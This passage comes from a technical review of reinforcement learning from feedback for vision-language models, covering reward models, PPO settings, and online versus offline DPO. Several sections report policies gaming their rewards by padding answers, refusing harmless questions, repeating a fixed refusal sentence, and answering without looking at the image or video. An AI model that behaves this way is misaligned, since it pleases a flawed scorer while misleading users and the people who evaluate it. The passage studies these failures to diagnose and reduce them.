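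These were models answering questions, but the formula also applies to reward models, with c at 50% when they choose between two answers. On new pairs from the datasets they had trained on, Li, Wen and colleagues' reward models scored 91.4% when trained with images and 90.2% when trained without them, so retention was 40.2 / 41.4 = 97%. A model could therefore achieve nearly all of the improvement over chance from the text alone. This doesn't prove that the models trained with images ignored them, because the text-only models had learned to rely on text from the start.

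A stricter test would keep a trained reward model fixed and replace each image with an unrelated one. If the model relies on the image, its accuracy on hallucination pairs should fall towards 50%. If a model that scores 80% on VL-RewardBench still scored close to 80% with the wrong images, it would be recognising hallucinated answers by how they are written.

Indirect evidence also suggests that reward models rely heavily on text. *BaseReward* (2025), a study of more than ten preference datasets, found that pairs without images were surprisingly effective in improving a reward model's judgment of answers about images. Text pairs may teach general skills that also apply to images, such as spotting a contradiction. They may equally teach a style that scores well on the benchmarks.

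Training with swapped captions does not force a reward model to check the details of an image either. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, a reward model that learned only to prefer an image's own caption over another image's reached 99% accuracy in training. It scored 55.9% on Multimodal RewardBench, slightly below the 56.3% its base model scored. A model can tell a caption about horses from one about a kitchen by recognising only the image's topic, but a hallucinated answer usually has the right topic and a wrong detail.

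### Reward models without human labels

That paper's main recipe therefore uses errors of detail. It takes human-written captions and changes a single word in about half of them, such as "red fence" to "blue fence". Others get several changed words, reordered sentences or an ending from another image's caption. The reward model learns to score the original above the altered version. A one-word edit keeps the author, length and style the same, so the model has to rely mainly on the image to tell which version is right. Generating 22,000 pairs takes ten seconds on one processor core.

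Only a tiny part of the reward model is trained. The researchers froze Qwen3-VL, averaged its internal representation over the words of the answer and fitted one weight for each coordinate, 2,048 in the smallest version. They used a layer below the top because the last layer was never the best. The choice of layer made a difference of 5.8 points. They made that choice using Multimodal RewardBench, a human-labelled benchmark, so VL-RewardBench is the fairer test.

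On its hallucination pairs, the 8-billion-parameter reward model scored 76.5%. The same frozen Qwen3-VL scored 55.4% when the researchers took the answer it gave the higher probability. The model therefore already contained the information needed to recognise many hallucinations, but its probabilities reflected little of it. This weakens the objection that a reward model copied from the policy must miss the same errors. The objection still holds for details that the image encoder loses.

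Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Multimodal Hallucination via Phase-wise Self-reward*, trained a reward model on LLaVA-1.5's judgments of its own descriptions. They had LLaVA-1.5 describe images under conditions that provoke hallucination, such as added noise or a prompt that invites speculation. They then split the descriptions into short phrases and asked LLaVA-1.5 whether each phrase fit the clean image. A small reward model based on CLIP learned to place phrases judged true closer to the image than phrases judged false. They weighted each training pair by p⁺ · p⁻, the product of LLaVA-1.5's confidence in the two verdicts, so a pair with both confidences at 0.9 has a weight of 0.81, and a pair with both at 0.6 has a weight of 0.36.

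The reward model scores each phrase as LLaVA-1.5 writes it. Zhang, Bai and colleagues found that hallucinations are most frequent at the start of a phrase. When a phrase scores below a threshold, their method tries up to five different first words and, if none is good enough, pushes the model harder towards words that depend on the image. The method therefore avoids writing dozens of complete answers. On AMBER, the share of LLaVA-1.5's answers with a hallucination fell from 36.4% to 20.1%, and the share of labelled objects it mentioned fell from 51.0% to 48.2%. At the strictest setting, answers took four times as long as with M3ID, another method that intervenes during writing.

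Their figures for the reward model's accuracy are hard to interpret. They report 72.0% on M-HalDetect and 80.5% on a similar test from AMBER. In a test with two classes, accuracy a, precision p and recall r together determine what share of the items belongs to the positive class:

share = (1 − a) / (1 − 2r + r/p).

On M-HalDetect, the share of phrases with one label works out to 82% from the new reward model's figures, 75% from those of OpenCLIP, the model it started from, and 45% from a third model's. A test set can have only one such share, so these figures cannot all be simple counts over the same phrases. If 82% is right, always choosing the more common label would beat the reported accuracy. The reduction in hallucination on AMBER is better evidence that the reward model works.

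### Benchmark scores and usefulness

Li, Wei and colleagues argue that a judge's score on VL-RewardBench predicts how useful the judge will be. They had six judges choose the best of eight answers to each question from MMMU-Pro, a test of college-level knowledge. The judges' benchmark scores correlated with the resulting accuracy gains at above 0.9. When GPT-4o chose, LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy rose from 35.7% to 52.5%. But these questions have definite answers and test knowledge more than faithful description.

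*Learning What Matters* used several reward models to rank answers in LLaVA-RLHF's data, trained LLaVA-OneVision with DPO on each set of pairs, and measured the average rating on MMHal-Bench, a hallucination benchmark. The rating was 3.2 before training.

| Reward model that ranked the pairs | Hallucination pairs correct, VL-RewardBench | MMHal-Bench rating after training |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Critic | 38.3% | 3.9 |
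| MM-RLHF's reward model | 50.5% | 4.1 |
| UnifiedReward | 58.6% | 4.0 |
| IXC-2.5-Reward | 65.3% | 4.1 |
| VL-MDR | 75.2% | 4.2 |
| Skywork-VL-Reward | 79.8% | 4.2 |

Better judges gave slightly better results, but even LLaVA-Critic, which scores below chance on VL-RewardBench, produced about 70% of the largest gain. Most pairs in ordinary training data are evidently easier to judge than those in the benchmark. Part of the gain may also come from more informative answers rather than fewer hallucinations.

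*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* found that the reward model with the lowest benchmark accuracy was the best at choosing captions without absent objects. Its researchers had Qwen3-VL write 16 captions per image and used different reward models to choose one. The two versions trained on altered captions did no better than Qwen3-VL's default caption. The researchers then trained the reward model further on 3,462 pairs of Qwen3-VL's own answers, which automatic checks had sorted into right and wrong. The share of chosen captions that mention an absent object fell 5.1 points below the default, while accuracy on VL-RewardBench dropped to 61.5%, from 66.9% and 68.2% for the two earlier versions. Pairs from Qwen3-VL's own output contain the mistakes that the reward model has to detect in use, unlike a benchmark built from other models' answers. The researchers used the same count of absent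 COCO objects to label the caption pairs and to measure the result, so the gain may not extend to wrong colours, counts or positions.

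## Training instability and reward hacking under PPO

A reward model that ranks about three in four pairs of answers correctly may be good enough to choose among a few finished answers. Its errors matter more in reinforcement learning, because the policy keeps changing to raise the score, even where the score is wrong. Sun and colleagues trained LLaVA-RLHF with PPO, which limits each policy update in several ways.

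### PPO on a single answer

Suppose the policy receives the photograph of the café with the blurred sign and writes "The name is Rosa's", where each word counts as one token for simplicity. The reward model gives the finished answer a single score of 0.2. PPO has to use this score to determine how much to raise or lower the probability of each word.

For this it uses the value model, which estimates the final score before each word. The advantage of a word is the reward that followed it minus that estimate. PPO can also discount later rewards by a factor γ per token, and a second factor, λ, decides how far to trust the value model's later estimates instead of the actual outcome. Sun and colleagues set both to 1, so the full final score reaches every token. The advantage of token t is then

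A_t = R − β · Σ log[π(y_k)/π₀(y_k)] − V_t,

where R is the final score, V_t is the value model's estimate before token t, and the sum runs from token t to the end of the answer. The middle term is the KL penalty. Suppose the policy is now twice as likely as the starting model to write "Rosa's", and equally likely to write the other words. With β = 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 · log 2 = 0.07.

| Word | Value model's estimate | Advantage with λ = 1 | Advantage with λ = 0 |
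|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.60 | −0.47 | 0 |
| name | 0.60 | −0.47 | −0.10 |
| is | 0.50 | −0.37 | −0.10 |
| Rosa's | 0.40 | −0.27 | −0.27 |

With λ = 1, the name, which is the only false word, gets the smallest penalty because the value model had already lowered its estimate before the name appeared. With λ = 0, the penalty falls mostly where the estimates dropped, but that works only if the value model can tell where an answer goes wrong. Using λ = 1 avoids this dependence but adds noise. The noise averages out over many answers, since "The name is" also begins correct answers and invented names keep scoring badly. In a long description with one false detail, though, the false words are a small share of the penalised tokens. Min and colleagues also argue that a single score for a whole answer is easier to exploit, which is one reason PERCEVAL penalises particular words.

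PPO then changes the probability of each word, within limits. Let ρ be the word's new probability divided by its probability when the policy wrote the answer. PPO maximises the average of

min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ),

where clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) holds ρ within that range. At ε = 0.2, a common choice, a word with a positive advantage and a probability of 0.30 gains nothing from rising above 0.36. Sun and colleagues do not state their ε. The clip keeps the policy close to its own recent version, so over hundreds of steps the policy can still move a long way. Only the KL penalty ties it to the starting model.

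### LLaVA-RLHF's settings

Sun and colleagues list their settings in an appendix, mostly without reasons. The right-hand column gives the usual purpose of each.

| Setting | Value | Problem it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Answers per step | 512 | Updates that depend on a few unusual answers |
| Learning rate | At most 3 × 10⁻⁵, falling over time | Large changes late in training |
| Gradient clipping | Norm of at most 1 | One extreme batch that throws the policy off course |
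| Advantages | Normalised across the batch | Updates whose size depends on the scale of the rewards |
| KL coefficient | 0.1 throughout | Drift away from the starting model |
| Value model | Copied from the reward model | Meaningless estimates at the start |
| Low-rank updates | Rank 64 | Running out of memory |

Training ran for about 500 steps, or roughly four passes through the 72,000 questions.

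The value model started as a copy of the reward model, so it already had information about which responses earn high rewards. If it had started with random estimates, the first advantages would have been mostly noise, and the policy would have learned from that noise. The drawback is size, since training the 7-billion-parameter policy also requires a reward model and a value model of 13 billion parameters each, plus a copy of the starting policy.

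Low-rank updates made this fit on one GPU. They freeze each large weight matrix W and train only a correction B·A, giving W + B·A, where B has 64 columns and A has 64 rows. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, this leaves about 524,000 numbers to train instead of 16.8 million, or 3%. Models that start from the same weights can also share one frozen copy of them.

Fact-RLHF deducts 8 points from an incomplete answer, so normalising the advantages weakens the influence of the learned score in batches that contain such answers. Suppose 5% of the answers in a batch are incomplete and the rewards before the deduction have a standard deviation of 1. The overall standard deviation is then √(1 + 0.05 · 0.95 · 8²) ≈ 2. Ignoring the value model's predictions, dividing by it halves the effect of any difference in the learned score. A batch with many incomplete answers would mainly teach the policy to complete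 its answers.

Experience with text-only models suggests why so many safeguards are standard. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) describes plain PPO as unstable and prone to pattern collapse, in which the policy settles into a narrow way of answering that scores well. Scaling or clipping the rewards and advantages made training more stable. But in runs that looked stable for a while, the KL divergence and other warning measures kept rising, and the researchers infer that these runs would have collapsed with longer training.

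The time to collapse varies greatly between models. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) reports that the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 began to exploit its reward model after about 1,500 PPO steps. From about step 2,600, its reward collapsed and the share of comparisons its answers won fell to zero. The 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 lasted about 10,000 steps, and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 showed no clear collapse. LLaVA-RLHF trained for only 500 steps, although a step covers different amounts of data in different projects. Sun and colleagues report a subtler problem and nothing that looks like a collapse.

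### Longer answers with as many errors

Sun and colleagues blame longer answers for the failure of plain RLHF to reduce hallucination. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because they report no answer lengths or reward curves.

The Houston airport example shows the tendency, even though LLaVA-RLHF, the finished model, was trained with a penalty for length. The fine-tuned model's answer has eight words and LLaVA-RLHF's has 59. Besides naming a particular airport, the longer answer adds a baggage claim area, a lobby and a large sign that supposedly gives the airport's name.

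*Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) describes earlier work on text-only chat in which a reward for length alone reproduced most of RLHF's apparent improvement over fine-tuning. It adds that nobody had tested whether length also inflates the measured quality of vision-language models. LLaVA-RLHF would be a natural place to test this. If PPO with a reward for length alone raised the LLaVA-Bench score nearly as much as plain RLHF did, the human comparisons would have contributed little to that gain.

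#### Why shared weaknesses favour length

Let g be the reward that an extra sentence earns for seeming helpful, h the chance that the sentence contains a false claim, d the chance that the reward model detects a false claim, and L the loss of reward when it does. Adding the sentence pays if

g > h · d · L.

A reward model with the same visual weaknesses as the policy has a low d for exactly the claims that the policy gets wrong. Training then lowers d further, because the policy learns to avoid the errors that lower its reward and keeps making the others.

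A hypothetical example shows how this can leave a model no more faithful than before. Suppose each extra sentence earns a reward of g = 0.1, and each detected false claim incurs a penalty of L = 1. If one sentence in five contains a false claim and the reward model detects 60% of these, an extra sentence incurs an average penalty of 0.12. This exceeds the reward, so the policy keeps its answers to three sentences, with 0.6 false claims on average. Training then removes two thirds of the detectable errors. The chance of a false claim falls to 0.12 per sentence, and only a third of the remaining errors are detectable. The average penalty for an extra sentence is now 0.04, so longer answers earn more reward. If the policy doubles its answers to six sentences, each contains 0.72 false claims on average, more than before, even though the individual sentences are more reliable.

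In LLaVA-RLHF, the reward model and the larger policy started from the same 13-billion-parameter fine-tuned model. The reward model processed images at 336 × 336 pixels and the smaller policy at 256 × 256, but the reward model's higher resolution did not help with hallucination in the plain version.

Text-only experiments show inherited errors more clearly. For *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, varying only the random seed, and then made five reward models from each. Reward models of the same size were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons. The researchers then used one reward model to choose the best of many answers and scored its choices with the others. Reward models from the same pretraining run also overrated the chosen answers, while those from other runs gave them clearly lower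 scores. The gap remained in larger models. Preference training therefore seems not to remove errors that come from pretraining. The experiments compared reward models with each other, so applying the result to a policy and its reward model is an inference. It is more plausible for LLaVA-RLHF, whose policy and reward model shared more than a pretraining run.

Gunjal and colleagues built their hallucination detector from InstructBLIP's weights because earlier work had found that starting a reward model from the policy's weights makes reinforcement learning more robust and helps the reward model generalise.

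### Reward hacking with automated rewards

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, from July 2026, measures reward hacking in vision-language models much more systematically. The researchers used automated rewards and no human comparisons. They argue that the same mismatch arises with human feedback whenever the reward is imperfect, but did not test this.

In the main task, the policy must answer harmless questions about an image and refuse risky ones. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-VL models of four sizes on 2,439 examples, trained each with GRPO on 649 questions, and tested them on 320 others. They compared three rewards, none of which uses the image during training.

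| Reward | What it scores |
|---|---|
| Outcome-only | Whether the policy refuses or answers, given a label for the risk of the question |
| Answer-aware | The same, plus how many words of a reference answer the policy's answer contains |
| Evidence-aware | The same again, plus how many items the answer mentions from a list of things in the picture, minus a deduction for words found in neither the list nor the reference |

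The researchers designed the outcome-only reward to invite over-refusal. On a risky question, refusing earns 3 and answering loses 3. On a harmless one, refusing loses 1.5 and answering earns 1.5. If the policy gives a question probability p of being risky, refusing pays better when

3p − 1.5(1 − p) > −3p + 1.5(1 − p), that is, if p > 1/3.

All three rewards also deduct 0.01 per word. If an answer takes 100 words and a refusal takes 10, the refusal threshold drops to p > 0.23, so the policy earns more by refusing many questions that are probably harmless.

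Qwen3-VL-235B, a much larger model, judged the results. The hacking rate is the share of answers it classified as gaming the reward, for instance by refusing a harmless question or giving a stock reply.

| Hacking rate by model size | 2 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-only | 42.6% | 33.2% | 19.1% | 18.3% |
| Answer-aware | 25.5% | 16.6% | 14.5% | 11.9% |
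| Evidence-aware, keyword check | 27.7% | 20.0% | 17.2% | 14.1% |

Including a reference answer in the reward helped at every model size, which is consistent with the argument for giving reward models facts about the image. Larger models hacked the reward less, but size alone did not prevent it. With the outcome-only reward, the judge rated 54.9% of the 32-billion-parameter model's answers worse than the answers of the fine-tuned model it started from, and the average rating fell by 0.64 points on a ten-point scale. With the answer-aware reward, the average rose by 0.22 points, but the judge still rated 26.4% of the answers worse.

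Rewarding keyword mentions as visual evidence led to slightly more hacking than the answer-aware reward did. The keyword lists contained about 19 items per image, and mentioning any four of them added 0.34 to the reward, whether or not they mattered to the question. At each of the four model sizes, hacking increased by 7 to 11 of the 320 answers. An increase that small could be chance for one model, but chance is less likely because hacking rose at all four sizes. When the researchers replaced the keywords with a judgment by Qwen3-VL-235B, which reads the image, adding evidence to the reward lowered the hacking rate from 10.0% to 8.5%. They attribute the reversal to the more reliable verifier. However, they ran the second test on questions about charts, so the task changed along with the verifier.

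The newly rewarded failure rate measures hacking only among answers that earn more reward than the fine-tuned model's answer to the same question. In several settings this rate was higher than the overall hacking rate, so hacked answers were overrepresented among those that gained reward. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning creates new failures, but the measure does not account for how often the fine-tuned model already failed in the same way. The drop in quality relative to that model is better evidence of new failures.

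#### How the algorithm matters

To compare algorithms, the researchers used a deliberately absurd reward. It gave 5 points for one exact refusal sentence, 1 point for other replies containing "sorry" or "cannot", and −1 for anything else, with a deduction for long replies. They trained policies with GRPO, its variant DAPO, and RLOO, which compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the others in its group.

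| Hacking rate | 2 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 48–53% | 48–53% |
| RLOO | 67–68% | 67–68% |
| DAPO | 67.2% | 45.5% |

The figures for GRPO and RLOO are ranges across all the sizes tested. The researchers attribute GRPO's resistance to the way it rescales rewards. If one of eight answers contains the magic sentence and earns 5 while the other seven earn −1, the group's mean is −0.25 and its standard deviation is 1.98, so GRPO gives that answer an advantage of 2.65. RLOO gives it 5 − (−1) = 6, so the policy learns to produce the sentence faster under RLOO.

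PPO was not part of the comparison. LLaVA-RLHF normalises advantages over a batch of 512, which should also dampen extreme rewards, though one answer that happens to score very high stands out much more among 512 than among eight. A reward model trained on human comparisons is also unlikely to give five points to a fixed sentence. Its loopholes are probably smaller and vaguer, such as rewarding length or a confident tone, and the policy would take longer to find them. The clearest parallel is with refusals, because a reward that is too high for "the image does not provide enough information" would teach a policy to say so about clear pictures.

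### Answering without looking at the image

A policy can also raise its reward by relying less on the image. In their survey, Wang and colleagues call this language-biased guessing. The model bases its answer on what usually goes with the question's wording, then supports it with invented visual details. When the reward depends only on the final answer, optimisation favours guessing because the language model already has strong learned associations, and using them takes less learning than getting better at reading the image.

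Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking with Deltas*, tested policies trained on verifiable rewards with the images removed or replaced by blank ones. A policy trained with GRPO lost very little accuracy. One trained with DAPO did better on some tests without the image, by 3.5% on MathVista, a set of visual mathematics problems. The benchmarks may partly explain these results, because some questions can be answered from their text alone and raw accuracy includes correct guesses. Still, it is hard to explain why a policy that reads images well would do better without them.

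Gao and colleagues' remedy is a training term that rewards the policy for changing its answer when they mask parts of the image and for keeping its answer when they add harmless noise. Adding the term to GRPO raised the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL's average over ten benchmarks from 65.4% to 69.7%. The term requires no labels, but it encourages sensitivity to the image, which doesn't guarantee that the policy reads the image correctly.

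#### When a video model stops watching

Xu (2026), in *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?*, tracked this shortcut while training the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL with reinforcement learning on multiple-choice questions about videos. Xu repeatedly tested the model on videos unlike those in training, showing each video once with its frames in order and once with them shuffled. The shortcut score is the share of answers that stay the same when the frames are shuffled. A model choosing at random among the five options would score about 0.2.

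The score stayed between 0.75 and 0.78 for the first 16 steps, rose to about 0.91 by step 24, and then levelled off. A second run with a different random seed produced almost the same curve. Xu then added a penalty of strength λ (unrelated to PPO's λ) for each correct answer that did not change when the frames were shuffled.

| Penalty strength | Shortcut score after levelling off | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
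| 0 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.55 |

With λ = 1, the model first formed the shortcut, with the score peaking at about 0.89, and later lost part of it. When Xu applied the same penalty for 50 steps from a checkpoint before the sharp rise, the score fell to 0.60, but applying it after the shortcut had formed left the score between 0.78 and 0.88.

Accuracy fell along with the shortcut. In Xu's interpretation, the shortcut had inflated accuracy and the penalty removed the inflated part. The reward function suggests another explanation, that the penalty taught the model to answer some questions wrongly. A correct answer in the right format receives 1 and a wrong one in the right format receives 0.1, but a correct answer that does not depend on the order of the frames receives 1 − λ. With λ = 1 this is 0, less than the reward for a wrong answer. This affects many questions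 about a video, such as the colour of a car, because their answers are the same in any frame order. The study covers one model and one kind of penalty, so the step at which the shortcut appears may differ elsewhere.

None of these experiments used a reward model trained on human comparisons, but one could encourage the same habit. Li, Wen and colleagues found that, on pairs from the same dataset, reward models trained without images were almost as accurate as those trained with them. Rewarding a policy mostly for how its text reads would do little to improve its use of the image. In open-ended descriptions, the policy would still need the image to get the topic right, so errors would more likely appear in the details, as when LLaVA filled its description of a dining scene with objects that usually accompany a table.

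### How far the remedies help

The most direct remedy for padding is to deduct reward for length, as Sun and colleagues did. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tested the side effects of such a deduction. They trained a 3-billion-parameter text model with GRPO against a learned reward model and deducted 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens, with four random seeds for each. The deduction shortened the answers as intended, but it also made the policy express more confidence and lowered its accuracy on open factual questions, though not on multiple-choice questions. The deduction caused these changes, since confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels without it.

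LLaVA-RLHF's deduction for detailed descriptions is about 4.5 points per 100 tokens, which is in the same range, though the two reward models' scores may have different scales. For general questions it is 1.1. Expressing doubt takes words, so a length penalty could discourage the admission of uncertainty that reinforcement learning was supposed to teach. LLaVA-RLHF's designers could have checked for this by counting how often the policy admitted uncertainty before and after training. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking several such features in the trained policy's own answers. They reviewed 30 published remedies for reward bias and found none with enough reported evidence to show that it had removed a bias instead of moving it elsewhere.

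A KL penalty only partly restrains padding. Suppose the starting model would continue with another sentence 10% of the time, and the policy has learned to continue 90% of the time. With β = 0.1, the penalty for continuing is 0.1 · log 9 = 0.22. If the starting model would have continued half the time, the penalty is only 0.06. The words of the extra sentence add nothing to the penalty if the starting model would have chosen them with the same probability. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reports results for text models that are consistent with this. PPO's answers grew towards the maximum length, while PPO with a KL penalty produced shorter ones. But in the July 2026 experiments on image questions, the 2-billion-parameter model hacked the reward in 42.6% of its answers despite a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.04 and a deduction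 for length.

A stronger penalty also blocks improvement, since the policy has to move away from the starting model to become more faithful. Eisenstein and colleagues note that keeping the policy close to that model does not correct the reward model's errors. Another option is to limit the reward any answer can receive. In the experiments with Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, PPO stayed stable with a bounded reward but collapsed with the ordinary one. The bound reduces the reward for exploiting an error but does not eliminate it.

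#### Several reward models instead of one

Averaging the scores of several reward models helps if they make different mistakes. In Eisenstein and colleagues' tests on summaries, those chosen by averaging five reward models from different pretraining runs beat the fine-tuned model's summaries 90% of the time. The figure was 87.3% for five reward models that shared a pretraining run and 85.3% for a single reward model. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) found that under PPO, the more cautious ways of combining reward models reduced over-optimisation but needed a small KL penalty to eliminate it.

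Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain the limit mathematically. If J reward models have errors of variance σ² and average correlation ρ, the error of their mean has variance

σ² · (1/J + (J − 1)/J · ρ).

Averaging five reward models with uncorrelated errors cuts the error variance to a fifth of a single model's. At a correlation of 0.8, the variance falls only to 0.84 of the original, so five models are little better than one. Shared errors also can't be detected from disagreement among the models. If all five overrate a response that invents a clock by the same amount, their scores differ exactly as much as they would without the error. Afrin and Shihab prove that identifying a shared error requires a measure of quality other than the scores themselves.

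Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models in an ensemble shared errors in practice. After training for helpfulness against an ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were lists, compared with 8% in the human comparisons. Summaries doubled in length. When they trained for factual accuracy, the summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers, because all the reward models scored vague statements as safe. For images, an ensemble would probably need different image encoders as well as different language models. If all its members rely on CLIP and CLIP loses the lettering on a sign, none of them will detect that an answer gets the name on the sign wrong.

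#### New comparisons during training

Researchers can also update the reward model with human comparisons of the policy's latest answers. Wang and colleagues support this approach because a fixed reward model becomes less reliable as the policy's answers move away from those the reward model was trained on. They warn that a policy and reward model that adapt only to each other can end up with the same blind spots, and that systems that generate their own feedback still need human preferences.

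Annotators can easily see when an answer rambles, so new comparisons should correct padding fairly quickly. These comparisons would be less effective at correcting a wrong colour or an invented sign in the background, which annotators often overlook.

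## Online reinforcement learning compared with offline preference optimization

Online training, such as PPO, uses answers that the policy writes as it learns, while offline training, such as ordinary DPO, uses a fixed set of preference pairs. As the policy changes, the reward model used in online training becomes less reliable, and the stored pairs used in offline training go out of date. Several groups have tried to measure which problem does more harm and whether combining the two kinds of training avoids both.

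### Why published systems don't settle it

In a July 2024 study at Apple, Amirloo and colleagues point out that each earlier project changed the model, the algorithm and the data at once.

| Project | Model trained | Algorithm | Preference pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-RLHF | LLaVA | PPO | 10,000, ranked by people |
| RLHF-V | Muffin | DPO with extra weight on corrections | 1,400, corrected by people |
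| VLFeedback | Qwen-VL | DPO | 80,000, ranked by GPT-4V |
| POVID | LLaVA-1.5 | DPO | 17,000, with errors inserted by GPT-4V |

Comparing published scores can therefore give the wrong answer. On MMHal-Bench, Qwen-VL scored 3.02 after training on VLFeedback and LLaVA-1.5 scored 2.69 after training on POVID, which suggests that VLFeedback is the better dataset. But when Amirloo and colleagues trained the same model on each dataset, it scored higher with POVID (3.16) than with VLFeedback (2.96). When they cut both datasets to 5,000 pairs, the scores were 2.93 with POVID and 2.92 with VLFeedback.

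### Offline, online and mixed DPO on one model

For their main comparison, the Apple researchers kept the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.6 throughout and varied only the source of the preference pairs. Offline DPO used POVID's stored pairs. Online DPO used the policy's own new answers to POVID's questions, ranked by the 34-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.6. The mixed version tossed a coin for each example:

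loss = α · L(stored pair) + (1 − α) · L(new pair),

where L is the DPO loss and α is 1 or 0 with equal probability. They then repeated the experiment with the expanded RLHF-V dataset. The MMHal-Bench ratings below come from a judge that can see the image. LLaVA-Bench-in-the-Wild has 60 open-ended questions about varied images and mainly measures helpfulness.

| Dataset | Training | POPE | MMHal-Bench | LLaVA-Bench-in-the-Wild | Labelled objects mentioned |
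|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 86.4 | 2.75 | 80.9 | 68.1% |
| POVID | Offline DPO | 88.1 | 3.07 | 78.6 | 73.5% |
| POVID | Online DPO | 86.5 | 2.94 | 82.6 | 68.5% |
| POVID | Mixed | 88.0 | 3.10 | 82.8 | 74.5% |
| RLHF-V | Offline DPO | 83.9 | 3.26 | 70.6 | 64.3% |
| RLHF-V | Online DPO | 85.4 | 3.27 | 79.7 | 68.1% |
| RLHF-V | Mixed | 85.6 | 3.16 | 78.5 | 67.8% |

On POVID, offline DPO reduced hallucination more than online DPO. The model also mentioned more of the objects in the pictures, so the improvement did not come from saying less. It became slightly less helpful and lost about three points on MMVet, a test of knowledge and visual reasoning. Online DPO made the model more helpful, but improved its hallucination rating less than offline DPO did and barely changed its POPE score. Mixing the two methods kept nearly all of both gains.

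Some of these differences are within the noise. Elsewhere in the paper, the untrained model scores 79.0 on LLaVA-Bench-in-the-Wild instead of 80.9, and compared with 79.0, offline DPO barely reduced helpfulness. The researchers also tried many settings for each version of DPO and reported the best result, which tends to exaggerate small gains.

On RLHF-V, online DPO matched the offline hallucination rating and avoided most of the loss in helpfulness, even though it used only the dataset's questions and images and none of its human corrections. Mixing in the stored pairs helped little. With the same judge and algorithm, online DPO reached 3.27 on RLHF-V's questions and 2.94 on POVID's. That gap is larger than the gap between online and offline training on either dataset, so the choice of questions may matter more than the choice of method.

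### Why the policy's own answers can teach less

Amirloo and colleagues explain the POVID result by the strength of the signal. Every rejected answer in POVID contains an inserted error, so every pair is about hallucination. Two answers from the policy may not differ in that respect at all. Suppose the policy invents a particular object in a fraction p of its answers. Two sampled answers then disagree about the object with probability

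2p(1 − p),

which is 50% when p is 0.5 but only 18% when p is 0.9. In the remaining pairs the judge has to decide on other grounds, such as completeness, which may be why online DPO improved helpfulness more than faithfulness on POVID.

Another of their experiments supports this explanation. They trained LLaVA-1.6 on 5,000 ranked pairs from VLFeedback, and then on pairs in which the rejected answer was a copy of the preferred one with errors added by GPT-4. The hallucination rating was 3.00 with the ranked pairs and 3.33 with the altered copies. Helpfulness rose from 83.1 to 86.7, but the MMVet score fell from 43.2 to 38.0. The errors also had to be plausible, since the trained policy did worse when a weaker model inserted them or when obvious tags marked them.

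A better judge improves online training. With the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.6 as judge, online DPO on POVID's questions left the hallucination rating at 2.72, no better than before training. The 34-billion-parameter judge raised it to 2.94. The smaller judge still ordered 93% of POVID's own pairs correctly, so inserted errors are evidently easier to recognise than the differences between two answers by the same policy.

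A judge with still better perception might therefore close the remaining gap to offline DPO, which reached 3.07. Amirloo and colleagues suggest using a stronger model as the judge, or dividing the judgment into smaller tasks, as RLAIF-V does, so that even a weak model could give useful feedback. They did not test either idea.

### PPO and RLOO in the same study

The Apple researchers also tested reinforcement learning with a separate reward model. They trained reward models on the public preference datasets and first checked how often each one ranked held-out pairs correctly.

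| Reward model's training data | POVID pairs | RLHF-V pairs | VLFeedback pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| POVID | 99% | 34% | 59% |
| POVID and RLHF-V | 97% | 68% | 63% |
| VLFeedback | 76% | 53% | 82% |

The 34% is well below chance. The better answer is the unedited one in POVID and the edited one in RLHF-V, and Amirloo and colleagues suspect that the reward model learned to recognise which answer was the original. A similar model built on LLaVA-1.5 and trained only on RLHF-V got 12% of POVID's pairs right.

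They then trained LLaVA-1.6 on POVID's questions and images with PPO and with RLOO. With the reward model trained on POVID, the policy's answers collapsed under both methods, even though that reward model scored 99% on its own test pairs and DPO learned well from the same dataset. Training was stable with the reward model trained on VLFeedback.

| Training | POPE | MMHal-Bench | LLaVA-Bench-in-the-Wild | Labelled objects mentioned |
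|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 87.5 | 3.09 | 80.2 | 67.2% |
| RLOO | 87.2 | 2.72 | 78.7 | 64.6% |

PPO's hallucination rating was about the same as offline DPO's 3.07, but its policy mentioned fewer of the objects in the pictures. RLOO did not improve the rating. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning did not reliably beat the much simpler DPO. Policies with higher reward did no better on the benchmarks than lower-reward policies that had stayed closer to the starting model, which suggests that the extra reward did not reflect better answers. The best KL coefficient for RLOO was 0.4, four times the value in LLaVA-RLHF.

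This was a fairly weak test of PPO. The batch size was 32, compared with 512 answers per step in LLaVA-RLHF. The reward model was no larger than the policy and received no captions or correct answers. The paper describes a broad search over settings for the DPO variants but not for PPO. PPO also learned from GPT-4V's rankings, while DPO learned from POVID's inserted errors.

PPO's results were closer to those of DPO on POVID than to those of DPO on VLFeedback, which made the model much more helpful but lowered its POPE score to 81.8. PPO's reward came entirely from VLFeedback, and PPO used POVID only for its questions and images. This is further evidence that the questions affect the result.

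#### Other offline losses

DPO is not the only offline method, and Amirloo and colleagues compared it with two others, IPO and SLiC. All three depend on the DPO margin m. In a common form, their losses are

DPO: −log σ(βm),
IPO: (βm − 1)²,
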